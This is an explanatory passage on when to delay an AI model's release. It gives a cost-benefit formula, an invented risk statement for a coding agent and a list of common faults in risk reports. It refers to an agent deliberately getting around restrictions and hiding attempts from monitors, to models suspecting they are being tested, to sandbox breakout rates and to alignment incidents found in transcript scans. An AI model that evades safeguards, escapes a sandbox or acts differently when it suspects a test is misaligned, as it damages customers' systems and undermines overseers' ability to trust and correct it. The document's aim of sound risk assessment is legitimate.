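### Weighing a needless delay against a harmful release

A decision-maker can make two mistakes: delaying a model that would have done no harm, or releasing one that does. How much evidence a delay requires depends on the cost of each. Let *D* be the cost of the delay, *H* the cost of the harm, *p* the probability of that harm if the release goes ahead now, and *r* the share of the risk that the delay would remove. On average, a delay is worthwhile if:

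*p* > *D* / (*r* × *H*)

Suppose a two-month delay costs $50 million, the possible harm would cost $1 billion, and the extra time would remove all the risk. The delay is then worthwhile if the probability of harm is above 5%. If the extra time would remove only half the risk, the threshold rises to 10%. If the worst that could happen is $10 million worth of everyday deception, the delay isn't worthwhile at any probability, although some extra training might still pay for itself.

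The size of the harm also determines whether delay or release needs evidence to support it. If the estimate before testing is 1%, a test can justify the delay over a $1 billion harm only if its result is at least five times as common among dangerous models as among harmless ones. A contrived scenario in which nearly every model deceives someone falls far short of that, because harmless models deceive in it too. For a harm of $10 billion, the probability of danger that justifies delay falls to 0.5%. The starting estimate already exceeds this, so delay is the default, and the developer needs test results that at least halve the odds of danger before it can release the model.

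Developers have a reason to set the threshold too high, because they pay for most of a delay while other people would suffer much of the harm. A company that expected to bear only a tenth of a $1 billion loss would see no reason to delay until the probability reached 50%. This is a good reason to let someone outside the company see the estimate and the costs behind it.

Delay also deprives outsiders of a model's benefits. Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published software vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5. An engineer at Mozilla said Mythos had roughly doubled its predecessor's discovery figures on Firefox.

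Holding such a model back would leave defenders with flaws they could have fixed, although attackers could use the same skill.

A developer often gives up less by restricting a model than by delaying it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model with two sets of safeguards. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong filters for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations must apply for Mythos. These filters are meant to stop people from misusing the model. To limit the harm an agent might do on its own initiative, a developer can first release it without write access to live systems, then extend access as evidence from real use comes in.

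### A model statement

The following statement concerns an invented coding agent, and all its figures are invented.

> There is a 0.1% to 10% chance that, from January to June 2027, this agent will deliberately get around a restriction, with or without deceiving anyone, and cause more than $1 million of damage to a customer's live systems. The best estimate is 1%. The estimate excludes honest mistakes and misuse by customers. It assumes 5,000 runs with write access to live systems, and that the agent cannot change backups or its own permissions and completes about half of the tasks that would take an expert eight hours. In 20,000 replayed work sessions, the agent attempted something harmful twice. When testers told it to attack a copy of a customer's system, it succeeded in 10% of attempts, and the safeguards missed 20% of those successes. Uncertainty about the attempt rate alone gives a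 range of 0.1% to 4%. The upper limit is 10% because the agent showed signs of suspecting a test in a third of the sessions. The estimate expires on 30 June 2027, or sooner if the agent gains access to backups, the agent completes more than 70% of eight-hour tasks, monitoring finds three attempts in live use, or testers find a way to hide an attempt from the monitor.

The best estimate is 5,000 runs multiplied by a rate of 1 attempt per 10,000 runs, a 10% chance of success and a 20% chance of escaping the safeguards. The conditions for withdrawing the estimate are based on the same numbers. At the estimated rate, the company should expect an average of 0.5 attempts in six months, and would see three or more by chance only about 1.4% of the time.

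Like the invented statement, Anthropic's summary for Opus 4.6 names the model, describes how the company's staff use it, lists the safeguards and gives an overall rating. It also includes a useful judgement, missing from the invented statement, that the model's deception abilities are not strong enough to invalidate the evidence. It does not give a probability or name findings that would change the rating.

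### Common faults in reports

- *A rate without its conditions.* The report gives a percentage but omits the prompt, the tools or the number of runs. Someone who quoted 39% as the rate at which Mythos 5 breaks out of sandboxes, without mentioning that Anthropic had weakened the sandbox, would make this mistake.
- *A borrowed rating.* The report refers to an earlier assessment instead of making the argument again. The Opus 5.5 report took its rating from the August risk report, which covered events only up to 15 July. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, remarks that such a gap would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long.
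- *A summary that contradicts the body.* The first version of Anthropic's report on Mythos 5 gave the alignment risk as "low" in the summary and "very low" in the detailed section. Anthropic corrected the summary on 25 June 2026.
- *A search with gaps.* The report gives the number of records searched but not how the searchers chose them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that a scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts with internet access. That set contained a fourth incident, from January, which the company found only in August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.
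- *Awareness without its effect.* The report states how often the model suspected a test but not how its behaviour changed when it did, which is cheema's complaint about Mythos 5.2.
- *A review of something else.* The report mentions an outside evaluation near a conclusion that the evaluators did not examine. METR's review of Mythos 5.2 would be easy to misuse in this way.
- *Advice that needs missing information.* The evaluator recommends for or against release without knowing the model's safeguards or access. A careful evaluator would make the advice conditional, for instance by recommending release only if the agent can't change live systems.
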